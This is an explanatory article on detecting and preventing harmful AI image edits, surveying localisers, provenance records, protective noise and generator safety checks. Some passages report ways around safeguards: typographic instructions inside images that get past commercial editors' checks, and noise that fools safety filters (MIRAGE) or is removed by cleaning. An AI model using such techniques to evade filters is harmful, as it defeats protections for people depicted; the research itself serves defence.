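Detecting an edit requires different evidence from detecting an unsafe setting. A localiser is a network that scores how likely each pixel is to have been changed. Some look for breaks in the camera's noise or in compression traces, and others look for unnatural edges. Researchers train localisers on edited pictures with masks of the true edits, then measure how well the predicted region overlaps the true one, usually with pixel-level F1.

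*LocateEdit-Bench* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a test for editors that follow written instructions and need no mask. It has 231,000 pictures from four open editors: Qwen-Image-Edit, FLUX Kontext, Step1X-Edit and BAGEL. The source collection included background replacements, but the team kept only edits that add or swap an object or change its attributes.

These editors don't report which region they changed, so the team used ChatGPT to identify the object to be edited and a segmentation model to trace it. The resulting mask covers the object that was supposed to change. If the editor also altered a face or a wall elsewhere, the test counts those pixels as unedited, and a localiser loses points for marking them.

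SegFormer, a general segmentation model with no forensic features, scored highest after training on all four editors, with an F1 of 87.0%. Mesorch, a forensic localiser built on SegFormer, scored 86.1%. Wu and colleagues conclude that a localiser needs to use the content of the scene as well as low-level traces. Another possible explanation is that the programs learned which objects people tend to edit. All the test pictures were edited, so the results don't show what these programs would mark in an untouched photograph.

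A localiser trained on one editor performed substantially worse on pictures from others, and BAGEL's were the hardest. Ordinary processing also lowered performance. JPEG compression reduced SegFormer's F1 to 82.9%, and slight blurring reduced the F1 of PSCC-Net, an older forensic method, from 75.5% to 50.3%. Sending a picture through a few messaging apps might have a similar effect.

### When most of the picture was redrawn

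*DiffusionPrint*, a 2026 paper on locating inpainted regions, explains that decoding a latent changes every pixel, including those outside the mask, and destroys the noise patterns that localisers rely on. Some pipelines paste the original pixels back around the edit, which restores the contrast between original and edited pixels. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (2025) says that chat-based tools often regenerate the whole image by default.

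Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *TGIF2*, measured how much this matters. Their collection has about 272,000 pictures, made from 3,124 photographs, and separates edits pasted back into the original from edits where the whole picture stays redrawn. These are the average F1 scores of three localisers before any extra training:

| Localiser | Edit pasted into the original | Whole picture redrawn |
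| --- | --- | --- |
| CAT-Net | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| TruFor | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| MMFusion | 0.64 | 0.13 |

The two averages cover slightly different sets of generators, but the gap is just as large for a single generator. For object edits by Stable Diffusion 2, CAT-Net's score fell from 0.89 to 0.04.

Training on redrawn pictures raised TruFor's score to 0.78 and MMFusion's to 0.74. But localisers trained on pictures from one generator did poorly on pictures from other generators. Mareen and colleagues also found that enlarging a picture with AI, a common way to improve it, seriously weakens the traces localisers rely on.

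A localiser also needs a definition of the edit. *EDGER* (2026), another localisation method, notes that the edit is hard to define when the generator has redrawn everything. If the edit is every pixel that changed, the correct map may cover the whole picture, which is of little use to an investigator. If it is the region the user wanted to change, the correct map in the mayor's case covers everything except the mayor. But if the generator has redrawn the mayor too, that map wrongly suggests that the mayor's pixels came from the photograph.

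An investigator is probably better off asking three separate questions: did a generator process this picture, was the subject ever in this place, and which earlier photograph does the subject come from? A pixel map can help with the first but not the other two. Finding the mayor's official portrait, with the same pose and flag pin, would be much stronger evidence than any map.

### Detectors tested on replaced backgrounds

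Older forgery collections consist mostly of images with altered objects. *Zooming In on Fakes* (2025) added edits to regions such as sky, ground and vegetation, and to whole backgrounds. The closest test to the mayor's case is BG-REAL, a collection of 25,624 images that Uluirmak and Kurban built for *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (2026). They started with 2,485 photographs of people, vehicles, objects and animals, replaced backgrounds with real or generated scenes, relit some subjects to match, and made some smaller background edits.

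The most useful feature of Uluirmak and Kurban's work is its set of controls. Replacing a background also means resizing, recolouring or decoding the picture, and a detector might react to those steps. The controls are therefore unedited photographs put through the same processing. For example, one control goes through a diffusion model's compressor and decoder, so a detector that flags it is responding to the processing.

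B-Free, a detector of AI-generated pictures, flagged 94% of the photographs that had only been compressed and decoded in this way as AI-generated, compared with 35% of the untouched ones. A newspaper that relied on it could dismiss a genuine photograph because an app had processed it this way.

The table shows how often each detector was right at the cut-off that gave it the best balance on a separate set of pictures. The last column includes both untouched photographs and controls.

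| Detector | Trained on BG-REAL | Edited pictures flagged | Unedited pictures flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruFor | No | 59.8% | 28.9% |
| B-Free | No | 66.8% | 27.9% |
| Mesorch | No | 53.5% | 17.1% |
| Mesorch | Yes | 87.3% | 5.3% |
| Mesorch, with control training | Yes | 89.0% | 5.6% |

The localisers not trained on BG-REAL also marked the genuine subject as forged and left the false background unmarked, because they had been trained on forgeries where a small foreign object is pasted into a real scene.

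For the last row, the researchers added two terms to the training loss:

max(0, 1 − [z(edited) − z(control)]) and |σ(z(control)) − σ(z(original))|.

Here z is the detector's raw score, and σ converts it to a probability. The first term pushes an edited picture to score at least 1 higher than its control, and the second pushes the control to score the same as the untouched original. Training with these terms changed the overall results very little, but for small background edits, the chance that Mesorch scored an edited picture higher than a control rose from 78% to 86%, where guessing would give 50%.

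Even the trained detectors had trouble with some unfamiliar generators. For the best detectors, the same chance was 81% to 87% on backgrounds from SDXL and 82% to 88% on those from FLUX, compared with at least 95% for full replacements by the methods they had trained on. They had almost no difficulty with Kandinsky, a third unfamiliar generator. Unfamiliar subjects caused false alarms. Mesorch, when trained without any animal pictures, flagged 12.8% of unedited animal pictures.

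The trained localisers marked the replaced background, but this is weak evidence that they can detect edits. A program that marks everything except the subject gets a perfect score on every full replacement, and it would draw the same map on a genuine photograph. On the smaller edits, where the edited area isn't obvious from the subject, the best localiser reached an F1 of only 0.44.

Uluirmak and Kurban restored the subject's original pixels after most edits and included no commercial editors. They relit some subjects, and trained detectors handled those pictures well. An instruction-following editor that redraws the mayor together with the courtroom is harder for a method that relies on differences between subject and background, but BG-REAL doesn't include one.

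### What watermarks and signed records can prove

A provider can instead watermark pictures when it generates them. Its software adds a faint pattern to the pixels that a matching detector can find later. If the detector requires all 32 bits of a code to match, and an unmarked picture matches each bit half the time, a false match occurs about once in 4 billion unmarked pictures. A good watermark can therefore give much stronger evidence than a forensic detector with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

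The watermark shows that the provider's tool processed the picture, but not what the tool changed. If a service marks everything it returns, someone could upload a photograph of a real trial, ask for slightly better lighting, and get back a marked picture. An opponent could then use the mark to call the scene fake. B-Free's false alarms have the same cause, since harmless processing can be mistaken for a false scene with either method.

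A missing watermark proves very little, because the picture may come from a camera, from a generator that adds no watermark, or from one whose watermark someone removed or damaged.

A signed provenance record works differently. It is a statement attached to the file about where the picture came from and what has happened to it. Content Credentials, which follow the C2PA standard, are the best-known kind. The camera or editing program computes a hash, a short number that changes if the file's contents change, and signs the hash and the statement with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check

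hash(picture received) = hash in the record, and that the signature is valid.

If both checks pass, neither the picture nor the statement has changed since the key's owner signed them. If someone replaces the background afterwards, the first check fails. It also fails after a harmless crop, so a failure shows that something changed but not whether the change matters.

The signature doesn't make the statement true. A camera that hasn't been tampered with can sign a photograph of a screen showing a false picture, and an attacker who steals a key can sign anything. Records are also easy to lose, because software can strip them from a file and a screenshot doesn't copy them. Missing records are therefore weak evidence of forgery as long as most genuine photographs don't have them.

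If the mayor's picture carried a record from an editing program that listed the official portrait as an ingredient and the generated courtroom as an edit, the newspaper would know the courtroom was fake, provided it trusted the signer. But a forger would probably remove the record. Records are more useful to the photographer at a real trial, who can show when the camera signed the picture, and to the press office, which can check that the portrait it downloaded is the one it published.

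### When most edits are harmless

A detector's error rates don't show how many of its flags are correct, which also depends on how common harmful pictures are. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% of the edits on a service are harmful, and that a detector finds 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Among 10,000 edits:

- 100 are harmful, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 9,900 are harmless, and the detector flags 495 of them.

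Only 90 of the 585 flagged edits are harmful, or about 15%. In general,

share of flags that are correct = h·d ÷ [h·d + (1 − h)·a],

where h is the share of edits that are harmful, d is the detection rate and a is the false-alarm rate. To make half the flags correct in this example, the service would have to cut false alarms from 5% to 0.9%. Raising detection from 90% to 100% would barely help, because the correct share would rise only to 17%.

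Some of the judges above would do worse if their published error rates held on such a service:

| Judge | Detection | False alarms | Correct flags if 1% are harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented example | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 on separate pictures | 76% | 6% | 11% |
| GPT-4o on SafetyPairs | 39% | 13% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on separate pictures | 94% | 33% | 3% |

The figures could be better in practice, because the researchers chose safe pictures that resemble unsafe ones, and most ordinary edits should be easier to recognize as safe. Still, a service that automatically blocked every flagged edit would mostly block innocent users. It could instead send flagged edits to a slower second check, though a second model that makes the same mistakes as the first would add little.

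An alteration detector can't reduce these false alarms on an editing service, where every output is altered. It is more useful to a newspaper, though the share of flags that are correct depends on which pictures the staff check. With the best figures from BG-REAL (89.0% detection and 5.6% false positives), about 14% of flags would be correct if 1% of incoming pictures had a replaced background. If the staff checked only pictures they already had reason to doubt, and 30% of those had a replaced background, 87% of flags would be correct.

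## Protecting a photograph before anyone edits it

Detection starts only once a false picture exists. The mayor could act earlier by publishing the official portrait with a protective perturbation, faint noise meant to spoil later edits. Researchers also call this immunization. Background edits are hard to prevent this way because an attacker who wants a new background can discard most of the protected picture.

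### How the noise works

Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, introduced PhotoGuard, which later teams still use as a baseline. A latent diffusion editor begins by compressing the photograph x into a latent E(x). PhotoGuard searches for noise δ that moves this latent towards that of another picture, such as a plain grey one:

minimise over δ: ‖E(x + δ) − E(grey)‖², with every entry of δ between −16/255 and 16/255.

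The limit means that no colour value moves by more than 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. The search has four steps:

1. Encode the photograph with its current noise.
2. Measure the squared distance to the grey picture's latent.
3. Move every colour value by a small fixed amount in the direction that shortens the distance.
4. Trim any change that exceeds the limit, then go back to step 1.

After 200 rounds, a person still sees the portrait, but the editor starts from a latent much closer to that of a grey rectangle.

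Such small changes can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose a toy encoder multiplies each of 10,000 colour values by 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. If every value moves by 16 in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by 16 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1,600. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the output typically moves by about 16. Real encoders are more complicated, but PhotoGuard also worked much better than random noise of the same strength.

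A second version of PhotoGuard targets the finished picture instead of the latent:

minimise over δ: ‖f(x + δ) − grey‖², where f is the whole editing process.

The second version takes far more memory, so the team ran the calculation through only a few denoising steps. It also disrupts the instruction more. In one example, the user asks for two men at a tennis match to appear at a wedding. The men still get wedding suits with the first version, though the picture has visible faults, but they don't get suits with the second.

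Salman and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to compare 60 edits of protected photographs with the same edits of unprotected ones. PSNR, which is lower when two pictures differ more, was 19.2 dB for random noise, 14.9 dB for the first version of the protection and 13.6 dB for the second. For each photograph, they first looked for a random seed that gave a realistic edit, then reused it on the protected copy. Reusing the seed isolates the effect of the added noise, but a real attacker could try many seeds on the protected copy and keep the best result.

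A more basic problem with PSNR is that it shows that protection changed the edit, not that the edit failed. An edit meant to put someone in a courtroom still succeeds if protection only changes which courtroom appears. *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation* (2025) criticises the field's reliance on such distance measures and proposes a success rate based on meaning instead.

### An attacker who keeps only the face

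In the wedding example, the mask keeps only the men's heads and the editor redraws everything else. Write M for a mask that is 1 on the pixels to keep and 0 elsewhere. The editor then receives

(x + δ) ⊙ M,

so any noise outside the mask is gone before editing begins. If the mayor's face covers 10% of the portrait, 90% of the noise on a fully protected portrait is lost. In the toy encoder, the effect would fall from 1,600 to 160.

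The protector could put noise only on the face, but doesn't know exactly where the attacker will draw the mask. The attacker also has a reason to draw it tightly. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *DiffusionGuard* that masks larger than the head brought some of the old background into the new scene, while smaller masks allowed a wider range of settings.

Their method relies on a peculiarity of inpainting models. An ordinary diffusion model settles the rough layout first and adds detail later, but an inpainting model reproduces the details of a kept face from the very first step, probably because its training rewards copying the kept region. DiffusionGuard therefore attacks only that first step:

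maximise over δ: the average over masks M of ‖e(z_T, (x + δ) ⊙ M, M, ∅)‖².

Here z_T is the pure noise the editor starts from, ∅ is a blank instruction, and e is the editor's noise estimate. A very large estimate at the first step disrupts the later steps. To prepare for unknown masks, the program traces the outline of the face, shifts it inward by random amounts and uses a new version in every round.

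Choi and colleagues also built InpaintGuardBench to test protection against masks that the protector hasn't seen. It has 42 pictures, 32 of them celebrity portraits. Each picture has five masks and ten instructions, which makes 2,100 edits in total. A segmentation model drew one of the five masks, which the protector is allowed to use, and people drew the other four. Eight of the ten instructions put the subject in a new place or vehicle, such as a hospital, a gym or a bus, so the results mostly concern changes of setting.

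The main score uses CLIP to compare the direction in which the picture changed with the direction the instruction called for. A lower score means the edit followed the instruction less closely, so the protection worked better. AdvDM, an earlier method, adds noise to the whole picture.

| Protection | Known mask | Unknown masks | Unknown masks, after JPEG compression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.40 | 24.29 | not reported |
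| AdvDM | 23.77 | 24.27 | 23.63 |
| PhotoGuard | 21.17 | 23.30 | 23.64 |
| DiffusionGuard | 18.95 | 21.84 | 23.53 |

With unknown masks, DiffusionGuard lowers the score by 2.45 points, less than half the 5.45 points with the known mask. PhotoGuard keeps under a third of its effect, and AdvDM has almost no effect. By PSNR, where lower is better, AdvDM still looks nearly as good as DiffusionGuard (13.37 dB compared with 13.19 dB). AdvDM's edits differed from the unprotected ones but followed the instruction just as well, a failure that distance measures such as PSNR don't detect.

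In the last column, where the JPEG quality is 65 out of 100, the three methods score almost the same. Choi and colleagues describe DiffusionGuard as resilient to such processing, and at a quality of 90 it keeps a clear lead, with 22.85 compared with 23.43 for PhotoGuard. But a portrait uploaded to a site that compresses images more heavily may lose most of its protection. Cropping and resizing had mixed effects. With unknown masks, AdvDM's score fell from 24.27 to 22.68 and PhotoGuard's from 23.30 to 22.55, while DiffusionGuard's rose slightly, from 21.84 to 22.01. The crop itself may make edits follow the instruction less closely, which would hide any loss of protection, but this can't be checked because the comparison doesn't include an unprotected picture.

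Human raters also compared edits of pictures protected by DiffusionGuard with edits of pictures protected by PhotoGuard, and DiffusionGuard won by about 17 percentage points. The raters chose the better of two edits, so the survey shows which protection damaged the edits more, but not how many protected edits could still fool someone.

### Disrupting the link between a word and a region

Lo, Yeo and colleagues, in *Distraction is All You Need*, a 2024 conference paper, protect a chosen subject by a different route. The protector names the subject with a word w, such as "woman", and the method uses the diffusion model's attention maps to find the region M where the original photograph responds strongly to that word. It then searches for noise that weakens the response there:

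minimise over δ: ‖A(M ⊙ (x + δ), w)‖₁.

A is the sum of the attention maps from all the network's layers, and the double bars denote the sum of its entries. If the editor can no longer locate the woman, it should have trouble building a new scene around her.

The program treats each denoising step separately and averages the results from ten steps, so its memory use barely grows with the number of steps. The noise limit is 0.06, or about 15 on the 0-to-255 scale.

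Lo and colleagues tested their method on 150 generated pictures of three kinds of object, with 20 random seeds for each edit. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model they used to make the noise, their method lowered PSNR to 15.1 dB, compared with 18.8 dB for the first version of PhotoGuard. On Stable Diffusion 2.0 the results were much closer, at 18.1 dB for their method and 18.6 dB for PhotoGuard.

Those figures come from edits without a mask. For inpainting, Lo and colleagues show only sample pictures. In one, the editor fails to recognise a corgi and draws a second one. They argue that the protection survives inpainting as long as the attacker keeps the protected region, but a mask may keep only part of it. If the word is "man" and the attacker keeps only the face, noise on the suit is lost as before. They also concede that blurring or JPEG compression may undo the protection.

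### Blocking harmful edits and allowing the rest

PhotoGuard, DiffusionGuard and the attention method make every edit worse, harmless or not. Shen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *TarPro*, try to block only the harmful ones. They treat a harmful instruction as a harmless one with something explicit added, such as a request for a scarf that also asks for nudity. The protected photograph should then give the harmless result in both cases:

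minimise Σ ‖g(x + δ, harmful) − g(x, harmless)‖² + 0.1 · Σ ‖g(x + δ, harmless) − g(x, harmless)‖².

Here g is the editor. The first sum removes the explicit part, and the second keeps ordinary edits unchanged. A small network produces the noise, which stays within 8/255, half of PhotoGuard's limit. The team trained the network with 10 harmless and 30 harmful instructions and tested it with others.

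The photographs are AI-generated portraits. An automatic checker found explicit content in these shares of the edits made with harmful instructions:

| Editor | Unprotected | PhotoGuard | TarPro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructPix2Pix | 49.34% | 33.62% | 9.85% |
| MagicBrush | 51.39% | 48.00% | 9.49% |
| HQ-Edit | 47.40% | 85.32% | 11.07% |

PhotoGuard's result on HQ-Edit is surprising, since protection should not produce more explicit pictures. The checker might be misclassifying distorted pictures, and if so, some of the other figures may be wrong too. TarPro also left harmless edits more intact than the other methods did, though less so on HQ-Edit. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, harmless edits with and without TarPro scored 0.88 on InstructPix2Pix and 0.63 on HQ-Edit.

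TarPro wouldn't help the mayor, because its network is trained to allow background edits. The harmless instructions used in training include moving a woman to a beach or a desert. A request to show the mayor in the defendant's seat also contains no explicit content to remove.

The same formula could in principle cover damaging settings. A protector could pair "in the defendant's seat" with "in an office" and train noise that makes the first prompt produce the second setting. The protector would have an advantage over a safety filter, which has to identify the man in the picture as a mayor, because the protector already knows who he is. The noise would affect only this portrait, so an actor could still add a courtroom background to their own photo.

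But somebody would have to list the damaging settings in advance. A hospital bed would suggest that the mayor is ill, and a rival party's rally would suggest that the mayor has switched sides. These scenes look very different, so noise trained on courtrooms may give no protection against edits that use hospitals. Shen and colleagues didn't test anything of this kind.

It is also unclear how much the mayor needs protection that blocks only certain edits. The press office can keep an unprotected original for its own edits and publish only the protected copy, so blocking every edit would cause it little trouble. But that would hinder other people with honest reasons to edit the published portrait, such as a designer extending the background to fit a poster.

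### Current commercial editors

Choi and colleagues focused on masked editors because mask-free ones were poor at this kind of attack. When they asked InstructPix2Pix to change the background to a jail, it often turned the celebrity into someone else. Newer editors usually keep the likeness, so an attacker can upload the whole portrait to a commercial service without a mask. But the person protecting the photograph can't inspect the service's model to tune the protective noise.

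The most direct test of such services comes from *MIRAGE*, a protection method from June 2026 (unrelated to the study of FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-Edit with the same name). The paper tested OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and xAI's Grok Imagine on 100 pictures from an editing benchmark and on 48 photographs of people with the instruction to put the person inside an office, which is a plain background edit.

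PhotoGuard and two later methods designed to transfer better, BlurGuard and TDAE, gave almost no protection on any of the three commercial services. The team had tuned the methods' noise on FLUX.2 Klein, a current open editor, where it did spoil the edits. One likely reason is that the noise depends on the details of one model's encoder, and a commercial service may work quite differently. The team concludes that no existing method protects against these services, but its comparison left out DiffusionGuard, the attention method and TarPro.

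The *MIRAGE* team's own method attacks the safety filter instead of the editor. Its noise makes the photograph resemble forbidden material to a computer, so the service refuses to edit it:

maximise over δ: Σᵢ similarity(Fᵢ(x + δ), Fᵢ(forbidden examples)), with every entry of δ between −16/255 and 16/255.

The Fᵢ are open models that turn pictures into numbers, and several are versions of CLIP. The team can't inspect the commercial filters, but noise that works on many open models has a better chance of working on an unknown one. Sexual content was the best target because the services moderate it most strictly.

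Each of the three services refused more than 88% of the protected pictures, and GPT-Image-2 refused nearly all of them. JPEG compression at a quality of 50, resizing to half the size and a simulated screenshot made little or no difference. A square crop with sharpening, like that used on a social network, lowered GPT-Image-2's refusal rate to about 72%. The team ran these tests on the 48 photographs of people, so the sampling error on that figure is about 6 points.

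Attackers with their own open models did better. Cleaning the picture with such a model before editing lowered GPT-Image-2's refusal rate to about 56%. Some of the cleaned pictures gave poor edits, and if those count as protected, the lowest protection rate for any service was 65%, on Gemini.

An attacker also needs only one service to edit the picture. If each of the three independently refused 90% of protected pictures, all three would refuse only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of them. The noise works by triggering a safety filter, so the mayor would need a different kind of noise against an open editor without one.

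This protection works by causing a false alarm, so a social network with a similar filter might also block the mayor's portrait as sexual content. Providers also have reason to repair filters that faint noise can fool, since similar noise might make a forbidden picture look acceptable. *MIRAGE* predicts that providers will tolerate false alarms because missed harms expose them to legal risk. But services can change their filters without notice, and the published rates date from 10 June 2026.

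### Old photographs and new models

The main objection to protective noise is that a published photograph stays the same while editing models keep changing. Whoever publishes it has to choose the noise beforehand, and an attacker can wait for a model that the noise doesn't affect. Salman and colleagues raised this objection against their own method, and later tests support it. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) reports that, for every method it compares, noise made on Stable Diffusion 1.5 tends to work less well on version 3, which uses a different type of network.

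DiffusionGuard's result on Stable Diffusion 2.0 is harder to interpret. DiffusionGuard reports that the protection carries over to that model, and its sample pictures do show failed edits. But with unknown masks, the method scored 23.21 on the CLIP measure, slightly worse than the 22.88 of SDS(-), an older method that covers the whole picture with noise. The paper gives no score for unprotected pictures on that model.

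One response is to keep designing better noise. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of the field, lists recent methods for newer network types and for inpainting under unknown conditions. Each could still fail on future editing models.

Salman and colleagues propose that model developers offer a tool that adds protective noise to users' photographs, then train their future models to fail on any photograph containing it. The protection would then not depend on a weakness that the next model might lack, because the developer would build one in. *GuardDoor* (2025) tests a version of this idea by fine-tuning an editor's encoder to recognise a faint pattern in protected photographs. It reports that this protection survives JPEG compression and noise removal better than PhotoGuard's.

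Whether this answers the objection depends on which developers cooperate. It could work for a few large services if their developers agree on a pattern or recognise each other's. It wouldn't stop someone who runs an older open model or one from a developer that refuses to take part. Salman and colleagues accept that no method can prevent every malicious edit, since people can still use Photoshop, and aim only to make such edits harder. By that standard, protection has some value if it forces an attacker to use a weaker open editor instead of the best commercial ones, because the false picture may be less convincing.

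None of this protects photographs that are already public. *BlurGuard* (2025) points out that an attacker who finds an unprotected copy can edit that one instead. A mayor has probably appeared in hundreds of press photographs, and protecting the next official portrait leaves those unprotected. A private person with few pictures online could benefit more, if friends don't post unprotected ones.

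## Checks inside and around the generator

Protective noise is the only defence the mayor controls. Whoever trains or runs the generator can place checks at five other points, and each check receives a different part of the request.

| Where the check acts | What it receives | Can it respond to subject and setting together? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | One training picture at a time | No, because nobody has made the request yet |
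| Text encoding | The instruction | Only if the words describe both |
| Joint request | The photograph and the instruction | Yes |
| Finished picture | The output | Yes |
| Conversation history | Every upload, instruction and output so far | Yes |

The matched test also works for requests. It shows a mayor and an actor, each in a park and in the defendant's seat in a courtroom, and forbids only the mayor in the defendant's seat. A filter that reads only the instruction scores 0 because the wording is the same for the mayor and the actor. A filter that receives only the photograph also scores 0, because the photograph is the same whether the request is for the park or the courtroom.

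Running both filters and refusing whenever either one raises a flag can be worse than having neither. Suppose the text filter flags every courtroom and the photograph filter flags every mayor. Only the actor in the park gets through, and the score is

[1 − 1] − [1 − 0] = −1.

If the service refuses only when both filters flag the request, it gets all four cases right and scores 1. So a joint check can be simple, provided one filter recognises the mayor and the other has a good list of damaging settings.

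### Removing unsafe pictures before training

A developer can filter the training data so that the model never learns from unsafe pictures. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They trained the same text-to-image model several times, changing only the training pictures, and had each version generate 10,000 pictures, 9,000 from prompts that tried to get something unsafe and 1,000 from harmless prompts. They assessed the results mainly with LlavaGuard, a vision-language model that checks pictures against a safety policy.

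These are the results for the versions with about 8 million training pictures:

| Unsafe share of the training pictures | Unsafe share of the outputs |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

The proportion of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe pictures, 20.6% of outputs were unsafe when the collection held 8 million pictures and 26.2% when it held 1 million.

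Filtering reduced the problem, but the rate levelled off at 16.6%. Unsafe pictures that the filter missed explain only a little of that. When the team kept only pictures that four judges all considered safe, the rate was still 13.6%, and a model trained on filtered real photographs reached 23.1%. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the model composes unsafe scenes out of safe pictures. They ruled out other explanations but did not test this one directly. It fits the mayor's case well, because official portraits and empty courtrooms are both safe training pictures, and a model that has learned both can combine them.

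The effect also depends on the type of harm. Across seven versions of the model, nudity and sexual content rose with the unsafe share of the training data, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Hate and self-harm showed no significant correlation. The difference is likely because a model needs examples of nudity to draw it well, while a humiliating scene can consist entirely of ordinary people and objects. But with only seven versions, a correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

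False pictures of real people aren't among LlavaGuard's categories, so the experiment didn't measure them directly. The experiment also didn't cover editing, where the user supplies a picture of the person, so the model doesn't need to have learned that person's face.

Filtering did not measurably affect picture quality, and its benefit stays in the model when someone downloads it, whereas a separate filter is easy to remove. But later training can undo much of that benefit. After fine-tuning on a small collection that all four judges considered entirely safe, the cleanest model's unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%.

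### Checking the encoded instruction

The text encoder is the next place to intervene. Friedrich and colleagues tried SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to unlearn unsafe meanings. With filtered training pictures, the unsafe rate was 9.6% for SafeCLIP and 14.7% for ordinary CLIP.

In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) leave the encoder unchanged and add a small classifier after it. The encoder puts a marker at the end of every prompt and produces 768 numbers for it. They found that these numbers summarise the whole prompt. The classifier turns them into a safety score between 0 and 1, and any prompt scoring above 0.5 goes straight to the generator.

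If the score is lower, a search program removes words from the prompt. It looks for a shorter version that scores at least 0.8 and still resembles the original:

similarity = (e′ · e) ÷ (‖e′‖ ‖e‖) ≥ 0.5.

Here e and e′ are the marker's numbers before and after the change. The user then gets a picture based on the remaining words instead of a refusal.

In tests with Stable Diffusion 1.4, the classifier missed at most 5.48% of the unsafe prompts in any collection. OpenAI's moderation service missed 91% of those in the collection where the classifier did worst. In two tests with FLUX.1, SafeGuider missed at most 6.44% of unsafe prompts. It wrongly flagged 0.15% to 0.70% of ordinary captions.

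Rewriting a prompt seems to be less reliable than recognising that it is unsafe. On the same collection, rewriting the prompts removed about 83% of the nudity that an automatic detector found in the unprotected model's pictures. If safety were the only goal, it would be better to refuse the flagged prompts.

SafeGuider doesn't protect the mayor, because it never receives the portrait and the instruction is harmless on its own. If Qi and colleagues trained the classifier to flag courtrooms, SafeGuider might also delete the courtroom from an actor's request.

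Some newer editors give both the photograph and the text instruction to a vision-language model, so the resulting numbers can reflect the combination. A classifier like SafeGuider's could in principle use those numbers, but Qi and colleagues tested it only on encoders that read text.

### Asking the editor to predict the result

Hou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When the Prompt Becomes Visual*, use the vision-language model inside such an editor as a safety check. Before the editor draws anything, they prompt the model to predict from the photograph and text whether the edited picture would be safe, appropriate and legal. The check reuses processing the model has already done on both inputs, so it adds only about 3% to the running time.

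The team tested it on IESBench, a collection of 1,054 pictures covering 15 types of harm. The attacker puts the instruction in the image and leaves the text field empty, which gets around much of what commercial services check. On a fifth of the collection, GPT Image 1.5 let through 46.8% of the requests when they came as text and 71.7% when they came within the image. For Nano Banana Pro, the figures were 48.8% and 84.4%. These increases are expected given Yang and colleagues' finding that services rely heavily on wording.

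These results are for the full collection. A picture counts as high-risk if the edit worked and the judge, Gemini 3 Pro, rated its harm at 4 or 5 out of 5.

| Editor | Requests let through | Requests ending in a high-risk picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-Image-Edit, run locally | 100% | 90.3% |
| The same editor with the check | 66.9% | 61.7% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 70.3% | 52.0% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 80.9% | 70.6% |

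The first figure is 100% because the local editor had no safeguard that could refuse a request. The check refused about a third of the attacks. If it had refused the same share at random, the high-risk share would have fallen to 90.3% × 0.669 = 60.4%, slightly lower than the 61.7% the team measured. So the check was no better at stopping the worst attacks than the milder ones.

IESBench marks the region to be changed in each picture. A request to replace everything around a person may be easier or harder to judge, so these results don't show how well the check would work on background edits.

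Hou and colleagues say that the check is less effective against fabricated or misleading information because it would need broad, up-to-date world knowledge. Their results by category don't clearly support this. The check let through 53.4% of the misinformation attacks and 61.5% of the attacks that tampered with evidence, both below its overall average, compared with 87.0% of the attacks that added violence. GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro let through far more of the misinformation attacks, at 91.6% and 95.8%.

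The editing service knows that the courtroom in the mayor's picture is invented, because it is about to draw it, whereas a newspaper would have to find out whether the trial took place. The service still has to identify the person. A vision-language model may recognise a president, but it probably won't recognise the mayor of a small town.

The check can also refuse harmless edits. In a separate test, Hou and colleagues mixed about 105 attacks with harmless requests. The check caught 75% of the attacks and had an AUC of 75.7%. AUC is the chance that a check rates a random attack as riskier than a random harmless request, with ties counting as half. If the check answers only yes or no, its AUC is the average of the share of attacks it catches and the share p of harmless requests it allows:

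0.757 = (0.75 + p) ÷ 2, so p ≈ 0.76.

On that assumption, it would refuse about 24% of harmless edits, which is too many for an ordinary editing service.

This 75% detection rate is hard to reconcile with the 33% refusal rate on the full collection, because the sampling error with 105 attacks is only about 4 percentage points. The check may have been stricter in the smaller test. If so, the setting that gave 33% would also refuse fewer harmless edits than the stricter one.

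Someone who runs the editor on their own computer can remove the check, so it is mainly useful to a company that hosts an open model for others.

### What commercial providers say they check

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a "combined analysis of input images and prompts" to find malicious edits. The mayor's case calls for this kind of joint check.

OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. The two Images 2.5 models showed the user an unsafe picture in 1.09% and 1.41% of cases, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The published percentages for political content are consistent with a set of 282 prompts that produced one unsafe picture from the first model, two from the second and three from Images 2.0.

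The political results also depend heavily on which pictures the automatic grader labels safe. More than 90% of the political prompts led to a picture with that label. Some of those pictures may have left out the harmful part of the request, but others might contain a false scene that the grader failed to flag. OpenAI acknowledges that the labels may contain errors. The card doesn't report results for edits separately from those for pictures generated from text, so it doesn't show how well the combined analysis works.

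When OpenAI launched its video model Sora 2, it used a much simpler rule, restricting uploads of images that feature a photorealistic person, according to its *Sora 2 System Card*. If an image editor applied such a rule strictly, it would block the edit that puts the mayor in the courtroom, but also the press office's edit that puts the mayor in a park. The rule scores 0 on the matched test, like any other check that ignores the setting.

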